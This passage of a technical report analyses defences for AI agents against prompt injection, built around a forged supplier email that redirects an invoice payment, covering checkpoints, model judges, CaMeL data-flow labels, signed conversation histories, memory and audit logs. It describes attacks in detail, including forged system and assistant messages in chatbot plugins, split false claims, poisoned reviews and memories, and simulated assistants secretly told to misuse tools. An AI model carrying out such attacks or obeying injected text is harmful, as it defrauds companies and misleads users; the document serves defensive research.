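| R2, context | Track earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, and keep the user's original request where available |
| R3, evaluation | Judge actions against both fixed policy and the session's context, and validate their parameters |
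| R4, decisions | Support all five decisions |
| R5, receipts | Produce a signed record of each action, its context, the decision and the outcome |
| R6, identity | Link each action to the person, service account, agent and session behind it |

Three further requirements, R7 to R9, are recommended for an extended level. One concerns "semantic distance", a measure of how far the current action departs from the original request. In Errico's example, the user asks for a summary of quarterly sales and the agent tries to email customer data to an outside partner, which gives a distance of 0.72. Resilient Cyber presents this measure as a way to detect indirect prompt injection regardless of how the attacker caused the deviation. It would probably fail for invoice 4471, because the clerk asked the agent to pay an invoice and the agent is paying it, so the distance should be close to zero.

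R1 comes with a test in which the assessor configures a rule that denies an action, submits a matching action, and confirms that the action did not run and that the system recorded the refusal. This test is clearer than most clauses in the general standards, but the paper is less consistent about failures. R1 prohibits a fail-open mode, in which actions continue when the checker is unavailable. Errico's description of checks built into an agent's program treats that mode as a configurable option and only recommends against it, but an assessor would have to follow R1.

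The paper also compares four places to put the checkpoint, which differ in what information is available at each and how easily an agent could bypass it.

| Place | Resistance to bypass | Knowledge of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway on the network | High | Limited |
| Code inside the agent's program | Medium | Full |
| The operating system's kernel | Very high | None |
| A hook in a vendor's hosted agent | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor |

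A checkpoint in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can block a connection to a known malicious server, but it inspects bytes leaving the machine and can't distinguish a payment from a calendar entry. Errico therefore doesn't accept kernel monitoring alone as conformance and recommends combining it with another layer. For a hosted agent whose vendor offers no hook, he suggests checking at the tools the company itself controls. The company's payments service is a good place to check because every payment must go through it.

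AARM requires a product to be able to enforce rules but doesn't specify which rules the company should write. A compliant product could hold the payment to the account ending in 7716 only if someone had written a rule about changed accounts.

### Does the call fit the task?

A company can write rules for payments because it knows in advance what a good payment looks like, but it can't write them for every request an employee might make of a general assistant. Software can instead infer what the user wants and check whether each tool call serves that purpose.

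El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, combine this kind of judgement with fixed checks. The team, at the network company Cisco, worries mainly about a compromised agent program that sits between an honest model and honest tools. Its system intercepts all the traffic of that program and makes five comparisons:

- The tool descriptions the program sends to the model match those the tool server supplied.
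- The model actually asked for a tool call.
- The program calls the tool that the model named.
- The arguments are the ones the model wrote.
- The result the program passes to the model is the one the tool returned.

Each comparison has a yes-or-no answer and needs no language model. The last one could also expose some tampering with a conversation, for example if the program changed the account number in the invoice before the model read it. But the forged payment passes all five, because the model itself generated the call to `create_payment` with the thief's account number. El Helou and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, giving the example of a malicious system prompt that instructs the model to transfer money first. A tool description can also pass if it was already poisoned when the server first supplied it.

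In the second half of the system, a language model reads the conversation and writes a short description of the user's task. A model at the authorisation server then uses that description, along with the requested tool's name and description, to decide whether the tool is appropriate. If it isn't, the agent gets no permission to use it. The authorisation server never receives the conversation itself, which reduces cost and protects private details.

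To test this, the team needed conversations in which an agent requests a suitable or an unsuitable tool, but it found no public collection of them. It started with 935 test pairs of a task and a tool, drawn from 12 business tool servers. Five models labelled the pairs, and human annotators settled the uncertain ones. From these pairs the team built 3,242 scripted test conversations, some with distracting remarks added, and 1,870 simulated ones in which models played the user, the assistant and the tools. In the simulated conversations with unsuitable requests, the assistant had a secret instruction to call an irrelevant tool while seeming helpful. In one, a user wanted help deleting a file, but the assistant asked for a notification's identifier and dismissed the notification.

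The table gives two error rates for each model: the share of unsuitable calls it permitted and the share of suitable calls it blocked.

| Model | Single requests | Scripted conversations, several turns | Simulated conversations, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 2% | 2% / 4% | 10% / 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% / 2% | 9% / 3% | 13% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 15% / 1% |
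| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 20% / 2% |

Longer and more natural conversations generally made checking harder. Sonnet 4.6 permitted the fewest unsuitable calls, but it also blocked 7% of legitimate ones, or about 70 a day for a company whose agents make 1,000 legitimate calls daily. El Helou and colleagues conclude that such checks aren't yet sufficient on their own for long, high-stakes tasks. Newer models may do better. Each check requires two model calls, one to extract the task and one to match the tool, and a task that needs several tools requires a separate match for each.

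The test also leaves out two things that matter for the invoice. The matching model is given the tool the agent wants to use but not the arguments, so it would match "pay invoice 4471" with `create_payment` whatever account number is in the call. The extracting model reads the conversation only up to the first tool call, so the tests never exposed it to a hostile document returned by a tool. In CAISI's hijacking test, attacks written for a particular model worked far better than ready-made ones, and an attacker who knew a second model was judging the agent's calls could likewise write text for both.

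### CaMeL and the origin of data

The most direct defense against the invoice fraud would be a rule that blocks payments to any account whose number appears only in unverified email. Enforcing it requires software that can still trace the number to the email after a model has copied it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. The other reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but it can't call tools. An interpreter, ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the plan and attaches to each value a record of its origin. For the clerk's request, a plan might be:

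```python
invoice = get_invoice("4471")
emails  = search_mail("invoice 4471")
account = extract("current bank account", emails)
create_payment("4471", invoice.amount, account)
```

The amount comes from the accounting system. The account number comes from `emails`, and the interpreter keeps that label even though a model has rewritten the number as new text. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the company's policy for `create_payment`. If that policy accepts account numbers only from the supplier's record, the interpreter stops the payment. The email also can't add a step to the plan, because the first model finished writing the plan before anyone opened the mailbox.

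The restriction makes the agent somewhat less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that the system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantees cover only data flows that the policies forbid, so a false statement in an email can still end up in a summary, and an employee may act on it.

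Some work doesn't suit a plan written in advance. If a manager tells an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the next step depends on what the emails contain. The policy would also block payments to a supplier that had genuinely changed banks until somebody updated the supplier's record.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up about using the design in companies, compares it with other defences. A sandbox, which confines a program to permitted resources, can't stop an agent that is allowed to send email from leaking data in a plausible message. CaMeL can stop this kind of leak because it checks where the message's contents came from, and it works with models whose internals the company can't inspect. However, the paper finds a weakness in the language CaMeL uses for its plans, a restricted form of Python. Several of Python's features make it hard to prove, before a program runs,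 where its data can flow. The paper points to FlowCaml, a language whose compiler enforces limits on data flow in advance.

Newer specifications adopt parts of the idea. In Microsoft's specification, the host labels data by its source, and the manifest states which labels each tool may receive. The Agent Control Standard also includes tracking the origin of data as an optional profile. These labels don't reproduce CaMeL's separation of the two models. If one model reads the email and the invoice together and then writes an account number, the host has to decide which label the number gets. The safe choice is to treat everything the model writes after reading the email as unverified, but that would hold up most of its later payments.

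### Rules, judges and data-flow restrictions compared

The table compares the three approaches, assuming a company has written the invoice rules and the data-flow policy described above.

| | Fixed rules | Model-based judge | Data-flow restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged payment | Held, because the account differs from the record | Probably allowed, because the tool fits the task | Blocked, because the account came from mail |
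| What it misses | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for, and errors in the records | A suitable tool with harmful arguments, and text written to mislead the judge | False data from a trusted source, and false statements in the agent's answers |
| What it wrongly blocks | Legitimate exceptions, such as an agreed part-payment | Up to 7% of suitable calls in the Cisco team's tests with several turns | Genuine changes that arrive by email, and tasks that depend on what a document says |
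| How a standard could test it | Submit a forbidden call and confirm that it has no effect | Measure both error rates on unseen cases, including adaptive attacks | Plant a value in an untrusted source and confirm that it can't reach a protected argument |

For payments, fixed rules are the best place to start. They take little compute, they produce the same result every time, and the company already has the records they require. Data-flow restrictions are more valuable where no such record exists, for instance when an agent decides which files to attach to an email. A judge is better suited to flagging calls for review than to authorising payments by itself, because it can block honest requests and approve dishonest ones, and an attacker whose request is blocked may be able to try again.

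A standard could test the first and third approaches with clear pass-or-fail cases. The test of a data-flow restriction has to include the software that labels the data, because a correctly working check will still accept the thief's account number if the host has marked the forged email as company data. For a judge, the standard would need to set a limit on each error rate, and a fixed set of public test cases would soon lose its value as developers tuned their judges to it.

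As with ISO certificates, two companies could have the same AARM-compliant checkpoint but very different protection. An assessor would therefore also have to test how each company has configured the checkpoint, for example by submitting a payment to an unknown account.

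## What is conversational integrity, and how could a standard specify it?

A rule against sending money to an account whose number appears only in unverified email is useless if an intruder can relabel the email as a company record. Checks on tool calls therefore depend on an intact conversation, and a standard would have to define "intact" and state how an assessor can test for it.

### Four requirements

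No security standard appears to define "conversational integrity", and the phrase has unrelated meanings elsewhere. *VCT* (2026), a research paper on verifiable chat transcripts, uses "Conversation Integrity" to name a theorem that nobody can alter a stored conversation without forging a digital signature. Built In's *The Next Agentic AI Battleground Isn’t Autonomy* uses "conversation integrity" for sales agents that act in the buyer's interest.

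"Integrity" by itself can mean as little as no alteration in transit, as in the guide from RAND. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025) also includes the accuracy, completeness and quality of data. That is a reasonable goal, but an assessor can't test whether every email an agent reads is true. A testable definition has to fall somewhere between these two, and four requirements would cover most of it:

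- **Authentic source and role.** Each part of the context carries its true source and the correct role. Roles are the labels that model providers use for messages: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's earlier output and "tool" for results.
- **Unaltered content.** The text is the same as when the program recorded it, unless someone with permission changed it.
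- **Complete and ordered history.** No turn is missing, added or out of place.
- **No instruction authority for untrusted content.** Text from an email or a web page can inform the agent, but can't direct its actions.

A program can check content and order by comparing stored data. The rule about authority is harder to check because it concerns what happens after the model reads the text. The definition needs this rule because a perfectly preserved record of a hostile email would satisfy the other requirements even if the model followed the email's instructions.

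### Forged histories on 8,000 websites

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made components that add a commercial language model to a website. They searched an August 2024 archive of the web for traces of these plugins and found them on 10,417 sites. They then installed each plugin on their own test site and inspected the traffic between the browser and the server.

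Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, relied on the visitor's browser to send back the conversation history with each new message and did not check it. A visitor could therefore edit the request and add an answer the chatbot had never given. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which the model received as if the site's owner had written them.

The team tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. It worked on 56% when the team first inserted a forged system message, and on 55% with a forged assistant message.

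To test more harmful goals, Kaya and colleagues built a local copy of the setup and ran each attack ten times on 11 models. They report that forged histories made unintended behaviour three to eight times as likely, but the effect varied by task. With loosely written instructions, a shop's chatbot wrote code in 10% of runs when the attacker could send only user messages, and in 59% with a forged assistant message. Instructions that explicitly prohibited coding reduced these rates to 0% and 15%.

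Those stricter instructions did not protect the chatbot's tools. In one test, the attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a company-wide Slack channel. Even with the strictest instructions, the attack worked in 37% of runs with user messages and 71% with forged assistant messages. Forgery could not raise the rate for Google's models, which posted the link every time without it, but it raised the rate for OpenAI's models from 2% to 36%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But a newer model in the same plugin would still receive the forged message labeled as the assistant's.

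The study also found that 15 of the plugins could copy a website's pages into the chatbot's knowledge, and none of them separated the owner's product descriptions from customers' reviews. Seven gave this material to the model in the system role. Of 100 online shops the team examined, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from reviews, so an attacker might be able to influence those chatbots by posting a review. In local tests, attacks succeeded least often when retrieved text was in the tool role, and up to five times as often when it was placed elsewhere. Even with the tool role and stricter instructions, about 5% to 10% of attacks worked.

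The team told the makers of the eight plugins about the forged histories in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server by December. The maker of the second most popular plugin said that some workflows depend on modifying messages. Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but remains vulnerable. Neither company had acted on the problem with reviews by the time the study came out.

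The second company has a point about workflows. Some programs edit their own conversation histories for good reasons, so a standard has to specify who may make changes and how the program records them, rather than prohibit all changes.

### A tag for every turn

Kaya and colleagues recommend keeping the history on the server or signing each genuine message with a secret that only the server has. Moving the history to the server stops website visitors from changing it, but not an insider with access to the database. A chained message authentication code would protect against both.

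A message authentication code is a short value, or tag, that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for a changed message. In a chain, each tag also covers the one before it:

```python
import hmac, json

def make_tag(key, session, turn, role, content, previous_tag):
    record = json.dumps([session, turn, role, content, previous_tag])
    return hmac.new(key, record.encode(), "sha256").hexdigest()
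```

The first turn uses an empty string as its previous tag. The `json.dumps` function keeps the fields separate. If the program joined them directly, the strings for turn 81 of session `s-8` and turn 1 of session `s-88` would both start with `s-881`.

The program computes a tag whenever it stores a turn. Before each call to the model, it recomputes every tag, starting from the first turn, and stops if one differs from the stored value. The key has to be kept where people with access to the conversation database can't read it.

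Suppose turn 3 of the invoice conversation contains the accounting record, with the account ending in 0932, and turn 5 contains the thief's email. The table shows what the check would find.

| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An insider changes 0932 to 7716 in turn 3 | Detected | The tag covers the content |
| An insider relabels the email from "tool" to "system" | Detected | The tag covers the role |
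| An insider swaps turns 3 and 5 | Detected | Each tag covers the turn number and the previous tag |
| An insider deletes turn 4 | Detected | The program computed the tag for turn 5 from the tag for turn 4 |
| An insider restores an older copy of the conversation | Missed | Every tag in the older copy is genuine |
| The program accurately records the thief's email | Missed | Nobody changed the record |

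Suppose the clerk writes in turn 6 that the supplier has denied changing banks. If an insider deletes turn 6 and its tag, the older copy passes because turns 1 to 5 still form a valid chain, and the agent continues as if the clerk had never written it. To prevent this, the program can keep each conversation's latest turn number and tag in a separate place that the insider can't change. It then has to update both places together, because a crash between the two updates would make a genuine conversation look tampered with.

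No improvement to the chain would help detect the thief's email, because a valid tag is evidence that the program recorded this text at this point in the conversation, not that the supplier wrote it or that it is true. The tag is also weak evidence for outsiders, since the company has the key and could have created the tag itself.

### The coverage theorem

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, attempts to define which attacks on a conversation such checks can detect. It sorts attacks into three layers by what the attacker must be able to change, and each layer has its own check.

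| Layer | What the attacker changes | Check | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Earlier turns in the history | Compare a hash of the history with the stored hash | 252 of 252 | 0 of 600 |
| Content | Retrieved documents and tool results | Compare each item's source and role with a list of expected ones | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Instruction | The current prompt | Filter out phrases that try to override instructions | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

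A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes when the data changes, and computing it requires no key. The full study had 3,249 sessions. In the standard 15-turn session, the researchers introduced a false claim, such as 1 + 1 = 1, at turn 5 and checked whether the model adopted it.

A correctly implemented hash should achieve the perfect score reported for storage. The score is weaker evidence of how much harm the check prevents, because undefended models adopted claims planted in their history only 0.1% to 5.6% of the time. A model's training provides many grounds for rejecting 1 + 1 = 1 but no way to check a supplier's account number, so changing 0932 to 7716 would probably work much more often.

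In another 20 sessions, the attacker replaced both the history and the stored hash, and the check caught none of the attacks. A message authentication code would have caught them as long as the attacker didn't have the key.

Giovanny and colleagues also tested four older defences against prompt injection. These caught 10% of the edited histories and raised false alarms in 35% to 50% of clean sessions, although each defence was tested on only 20 clean sessions. The new checks increased the median response time by 12% on one model and 14% on another, compared with a target of under 5%.

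According to the coverage theorem, the three checks together block every single-step attack on the storage and content layers and never flag a clean session. The storage part follows from the properties of hash functions, provided the attacker can't change the stored hash. The result is correct, but it adds little to what engineers already know about hashes.

The content part of the theorem does not follow as stated, because this layer is defined to include every attack that depends on retrieved content, but the proof covers only attacks with a missing, mismatched or forged source record. The email about invoice 4471 did come from the mailbox, so its record is accurate and the check would let it through. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the proof but not in the theorem.

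The claim about clean sessions is also incomplete, because the proof does not cover the instruction filter. In a test with command-like wording, a version of the filter that uses a second model flagged 4.5% of harmless turns.

The preprint also claims, informally, that no software outside the model can detect instruction overrides without false alarms. Its argument is that outside software can't tell apart two prompts that are worded differently but have the same effect on the model. But software can compare the wording, and a detector doesn't need to distinguish prompts that have the same effect. The argument therefore doesn't establish the claim, though the claim may still be true.

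The experiments better support a weaker claim, that filters based on wording are easy to avoid. Two defences that had blocked almost all obvious override commands failed against the same command rewritten as a plain statement. With these defences, the model adopted the false claim in 49.5% and 47.7% of turns, compared with 48.6% without a defence.

Under a second theorem, an attacker can get past all three checks by splitting a false claim into fragments that are harmless on their own. In the invoice case, one email might mention that the supplier is changing banks, another might name the new bank, and a third might contain a revised payment form. None of the checks raised an alarm in 120 sessions with such attacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the false claim in 19.5% of turns when it was split into three fragments, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM-4.5-Air adopted it in 17.7% of turns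 with six. A different split attack, based on forged reasoning, never worked on either model.

A standard that requires checks only on individual messages would miss these attacks. A rule that requires checking the final payment against the supplier's record would catch the fraud, however many emails the thief sent.

### Source labels inside the model

Developers use an instruction hierarchy to try to make models treat sources differently. They train the model on conflicts between instructions so that it gives system messages the most weight, user messages less, and tool results the least. If a tool result contains a command, the model should treat the command as information.

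The hierarchy relies on correct role labels. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing a single label from "user" to "system" gives an attacker's text the highest priority. Such forgeries also fall outside the training examples. Giovanny and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *ChatInject*, in which fake role labels inside tool results raised the success rate of attacks on agents from about 5% to 32%.

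Models also differ in how far they respect correct labels. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system and user messages that conflicted. Some models prioritized the system message, some prioritized the user message, and in others the label had no clear effect. In the Gemma 4 family, the system message had more influence in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, usually followed the user. The researchers raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% by altering its internal activity, but they tried this on only four conflicts. The conflicts concerned formatting, word choice and style, so the results may not apply to payments or other consequential actions.

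*IH-Benchmark* (2026) includes conflicts closer to the invoice case, in which text returned by a tool contradicts the user's request. It found that how well leading models followed the hierarchy varied by model and by type of conflict. In published tests, the strongest models now resist most injected instructions, but none resists all of them.

A standard could easily require correct labels, because an assessor can check them in the text that a program sends to the model. A model may follow those labels more or less reliably, so the standard would also need to either set a maximum failure rate or require a safeguard outside the model that works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

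### A claim of provable protection

Gupta (2025) claims in *Can AI Keep a Secret?* that a system called Contextual Integrity Verification makes it mathematically impossible for untrusted text to override trusted instructions. The system gives every token (a word or part of a word) a trust level and a message authentication code. It then changes the model's attention mechanism, through which each token draws information from others, so that some tokens can't draw on others.

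Gupta reports that none of the attacks in two sets, with 346 prompts in total, succeeded against the protected model. Without protection, the success rates were 54% and 48%. Protection roughly doubled the response time, from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

The central theorem states that text with a lower trust level can't affect the model's internal processing of text with a higher one. For that to hold, trusted tokens must not read untrusted ones. The paper's formula has the opposite effect:

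| Token that reads | Token it reads | The paper's formula | What the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction, trust 100 | Web page, trust 20 | Allows it | Block it |
| Web page, trust 20 | System instruction, trust 100 | Blocks it | No restriction |

This could be a mistake in the paper that isn't in the software, but reversing the formula would not make the broader claim true. The model's answer inherits the lowest trust level in the text before it. Once a hostile web page is in the context, the answer has the same trust level as the page and can draw on it freely. The theorem would protect the processing of the system instructions, but not the answer, which is what the attacker wants to influence.

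The theorem also adds little for instructions at the start of the context. The kind of model Gupta tested processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so later text can't affect how the model processes earlier instructions, even without this system.

The threat model excludes attackers who compromise the servers or obtain the keys, including insiders who control the company's servers. It also doesn't address attacks between sources at the same trust level, such as a thief's email that contradicts a genuine one. A standard should accept a claim of provable protection only with a proof that covers the model's answers and tool calls, and an independent check that the software matches the proof.

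### Memory and summaries

Many agents keep information for later sessions, and anyone who can change that information can influence the agent's later decisions. *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, part of an early OWASP draft, contains requirements specific enough to test. It states that a system must not mix up different users' earlier prompts, and that nobody should be able to insert false records for other users.

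Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool that uses detectors and a written policy to screen everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. The tool might catch a command to ignore earlier instructions but miss "the supplier's account ends in 7716", which looks like an ordinary business record. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes a message authentication code check on every memory read, but places it at level 4, "Proactive", so a company at a lower level might not have it.

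Memory is harder to authenticate than a conversation because agents have legitimate reasons to rewrite it. When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the program replaces older turns with a summary. Users correct mistakes, and privacy law may require a company to delete personal data. A simple hash check would flag all of these changes as tampering. If the company turned off the check for memory, an intruder's changes would go undetected.

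The program can instead authenticate each change. In the scheme that Giovanny and colleagues describe, a change is valid if it meets a condition that software can check, for example that the agent's program made it within an allowed period. A record of a summary might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

```json
{
  "operation": "summarise",
  "made_by": "accounts-payable-agent",
  "inputs": ["s-88/turn-3", "s-88/turn-5"],
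  "trust": "unverified",
  "output_hash": "9c41...",
  "previous_tag": "e07b...",
  "tag": "52fa..."
}
```

The `trust` field prevents a summary from presenting the thief's claim as company fact. The agent might summarise the email as "the supplier's new account ends in 7716". If the program stored this sentence as the assistant's own statement, the record would no longer show that the claim came from the email. A summary should therefore have the lowest trust level of any text that went into it. One unverified email could then downgrade an otherwise reliable summary, but separate summaries for verified and unverified material would make this less of a problem.

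To allow deletion, each tag should cover a hash of the content instead of the content itself. The company can then delete the text and still verify the rest of the chain. Someone could guess a short text, such as an account number, from its hash, so the program should add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the text.

Even a correctly authorised summary can be wrong, and an attacker can also split an attack between memories. According to Giovanny and colleagues, another 2026 study, *Salami Attack*, spread a hostile goal across several harmless-looking memories and succeeded 75% of the time. Defences that examined each memory separately reduced the success rate by at most about 15%.

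### Draft clauses

The clauses below are drafts of what a standard could contain. To run the tests, an assessor would need a test copy of the system, access to its conversation store, and a log of the exact text the model receives. A "protected argument" is a field in a tool call, such as `payee_account`, whose value the company has decided untrusted text must not determine.

In the test for clause 7, the assessor replaces the model with a simple program that always obeys planted instructions, because a real model might refuse an instruction in one test and follow it in the next. Only the surrounding software can then stop the resulting tool call, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

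| Draft clause | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system shall assign each message's source and role itself, based on how the message arrived. | Send a request that contains forged system and assistant messages. | Neither message reaches the model in a forged role. |
| 2. The system shall verify a keyed tag for every stored turn before each model call. | Change one digit in a stored tool result. | The system does not send the altered turn to the model. |
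| 3. The system shall detect missing, added and reordered turns. | Delete a turn, insert one and swap two, each in a separate copy. | The system rejects all three copies. |
| 4. The system shall store the latest turn number and tag where users of the conversation store can't change them. | Restore an older copy of a conversation. | The system rejects the older copy. |
| 5. Access to the conversation store shall not give access to the key. | Log in with the store's credentials, edit a turn and try to create a valid tag. | The attempt fails. |
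| 6. The system shall label retrieved text with its source and give it to the model in the lowest-priority role available. | Plant a marked sentence in an email, a web page and a customer review. | Each sentence reaches the model only with the correct source and role. |
| 7. Untrusted text shall not determine a protected argument without separate approval. | Plant an account number in an email and replace the model with the obedient program. | The payment does not run. |
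| 8. The model shall stay below a stated failure rate under adaptive attack. | Run the specified number of attacks, adapted to this model, on unseen tasks. | The measured rate is below the limit. |
| 9. The system shall authenticate every change to memory, and summaries shall keep the lowest trust level of their inputs. | Have the agent summarise a planted email, then open a new session. | The record identifies the email as an input, and the summary is still labelled unverified. |
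| 10. Users shall not be able to read or change each other's memory without permission. | Store a fact as one user, then try to read and replace it as another. | Both attempts fail. |
| 11. The system shall block consequential tool calls when it can't verify the conversation. | Turn off the service that holds the key and request a payment. | The payment does not run. |
| 12. Legitimate changes shall not trigger the tampering response. | Run a set of normal sessions with authorised corrections, summaries and deletions. | The system accepts all of them. |

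Clause 8 still needs numeric limits, and a single limit for all agents would make little sense. An agent that drafts replies for a person to review could have a higher limit than one that sends money by itself.

The thief's email about invoice 4471 would pass through a system that met clauses 1 to 6, because it is a real email with an accurate label. Clause 7 would stop the payment only if the company had listed the payee's account as a protected argument, so an assessor should review that list as well as run the test.

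## How could an auditor check an agent's conversations and tool calls?

When the supplier complains that invoice 4471 is unpaid, the company may hire an auditor to find out what happened. By then the conversation is weeks old, so the auditor has to work from the stored conversation and the logs from the agent's program and the payments service. An auditor who examines an agent before anything goes wrong also has to test it.

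### Seven mandatory audit fields

The July 2026 version of the identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats logging as a security control. Companies must keep enough records to reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority, and the records must be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. The draft lists seven items that audit events must record at a minimum. The right-hand column shows them for the fraudulent payment.

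| Mandatory item | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent` |
| Person or system the agent acts for, if any | `clerk-17` |
| Resource or tool | `create_payment` at `payments.example.com` |
| Action requested, and the authorisation decision | Create a payment; allowed |
| Time, and an identifier that links related records | 2026-11-16T10:42:07Z; `pay-4471-01` |
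| Checks on the agent's software, or other risk signals, that influenced the decision | Software check passed |
| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

The last two items are not on the list in NIST's control AU-3. They would help if an intruder had replaced the agent's program, or if the company had withdrawn the agent's access after an alarm. They don't help with invoice 4471, because the software was genuine and nobody raised an alarm.

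The draft doesn't explicitly require logs to include a call's arguments, so a company could log "create a payment" without the amount or the account number. Even a record that includes the account ending in 7716 would, like the AU-3 record, not show why the agent chose that account. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including intermediate calls. The auditor would learn from that chain that the agent searched the mailbox before it paid, but not which message changed the account.

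### Tracing the account number to the email

The auditor can start by searching the stored conversation for "7716". The number appears in the thief's email, while the accounting record lists an account ending in 0932. This is good evidence that the number came from the email, but the method only works when there is a distinctive value to search for. If a recruiter's agent had approved a bad candidate, the auditor would have no such number.

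A replay gives stronger evidence. The auditor sends the model the same context many times, leaving out the email in half the runs, and compares the calls it writes. If the model writes 7716 in nearly every run with the email and never without it, the email is the cause. The replay has to use the exact text the model received and the same model version, which the provider may have retired. It also has to run against a dummy payments service.

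The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) warn in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions.

None of the seven fields records the source of each argument, but a company could add one, as it could under AU-3(1):

```json
"argument_sources": {
  "amount": "s-88/turn-3",
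  "payee_account": "s-88/turn-5"
}
```

A system like CaMeL, which tracks the origin of every value, could fill in this field reliably. An ordinary agent program could only look for matching text, which fails when the model reformats a value or combines several values.

### Hash chains and outside timestamps

A company could forge its own keyed tags, so an outside auditor needs better evidence. One common design combines a hash chain with timestamps from another organisation.

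Each log record contains a hash of the record before it. If an insider edits the payment record to make it look as though the agent paid the account ending in 0932, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But computing a hash requires no key, so the insider can recompute every later hash and produce a consistent false log.

To prevent this, the company regularly sends its latest hash to an outside service, which signs it together with the time. If the service signed a hash at 11:00, the false log will produce a different hash for that moment. The insider could still rewrite the 10:42 payment before 11:00, so a company that handles payments should send its hashes more often than once an hour.

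*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a transparency log for this role. The log is an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record, after which nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed with that content. The paper suggests using several registers where a company needs protection against the failure of one.

A receipt is not evidence that the record is true, because a compromised program can log the wrong payee and still get a valid receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore separately treat attestation, which is evidence about which software produced the record and how it was configured.

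Neither method can reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent's program makes a payment without writing a record, the chain has no gap, because the next record follows the previous one. Sequence numbers help only if the program assigned a number to the missing event. To find the payment, the auditor needs a record made by someone else.

### Records from the user, the agent and the service

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture in which each participant keeps its own records and a shared identifier links them. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

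The draft proposes four types of record. For invoice 4471 they would contain:

| Record type | Content in the invoice example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The clerk's request to pay the invoice, and the agent's replies |
| Action | The call to `create_payment` |
| Delegation | The authority passed on, if the agent had handed the payment to a treasury agent |
| Authorisation transition | Any change in permissions, such as the clerk's approval of a new payee |

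The sample action record in the draft also has a field that refers to the interaction that motivated the action. This field comes closer to explaining the payment than the seven fields do, but here it would point to the clerk's legitimate request, not to the email that changed the account.

The payments service's record is particularly valuable because it describes the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent's program reported. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. The design is meant for investigations after the event, not for blocking a payment.

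Birkholz and colleagues propose a format for recording the conversation itself. It has separate entries for user messages, model responses, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events, and the recording program can sign the whole file. The thief's email would appear in the file as the tool result from the mailbox search. Like a timestamp, the signature protects what the program recorded but isn't evidence that it recorded everything.

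The draft compares eleven laws, standards and guides. It overstates the case when it concludes that all the AI-specific ones require a record of inputs and outputs, because the clause it cites from the EU AI Act applies only to remote biometric identification. The draft also quotes guidance from the payment card industry, which is more relevant to the invoice. This guidance recommends logging enough, where possible, to audit the prompts and the reasoning process behind an output.

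None of this is a standard. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested an IETF session to form a working group on the subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). Kühlewind argued that system logs, tracing systems and authorisation frameworks each capture part of what happened, but that there is no common way to connect a user's intent to the resulting action. The request was declined on 6 July, according to its IETF page. The September version of the architecture is still an individual draft.

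### Event formats

Many companies already collect logs in general formats, such as that of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how a request moves through software. OpenTelemetry describes each step as a "span", with a start, an end and a reference to the step that caused it. The spans for invoice 4471 could include four model calls and three tool calls in the right order. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have fields for the tool's name and the call's identifier, but treat prompts, arguments and results as optional because they may contain private data. A company can therefore follow the conventions and still have no record of the account number.

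The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security events a common structure, so analysts can search records from different products together. For example, an analyst could use it to find every program that called the payments service at night, or every call the service refused.

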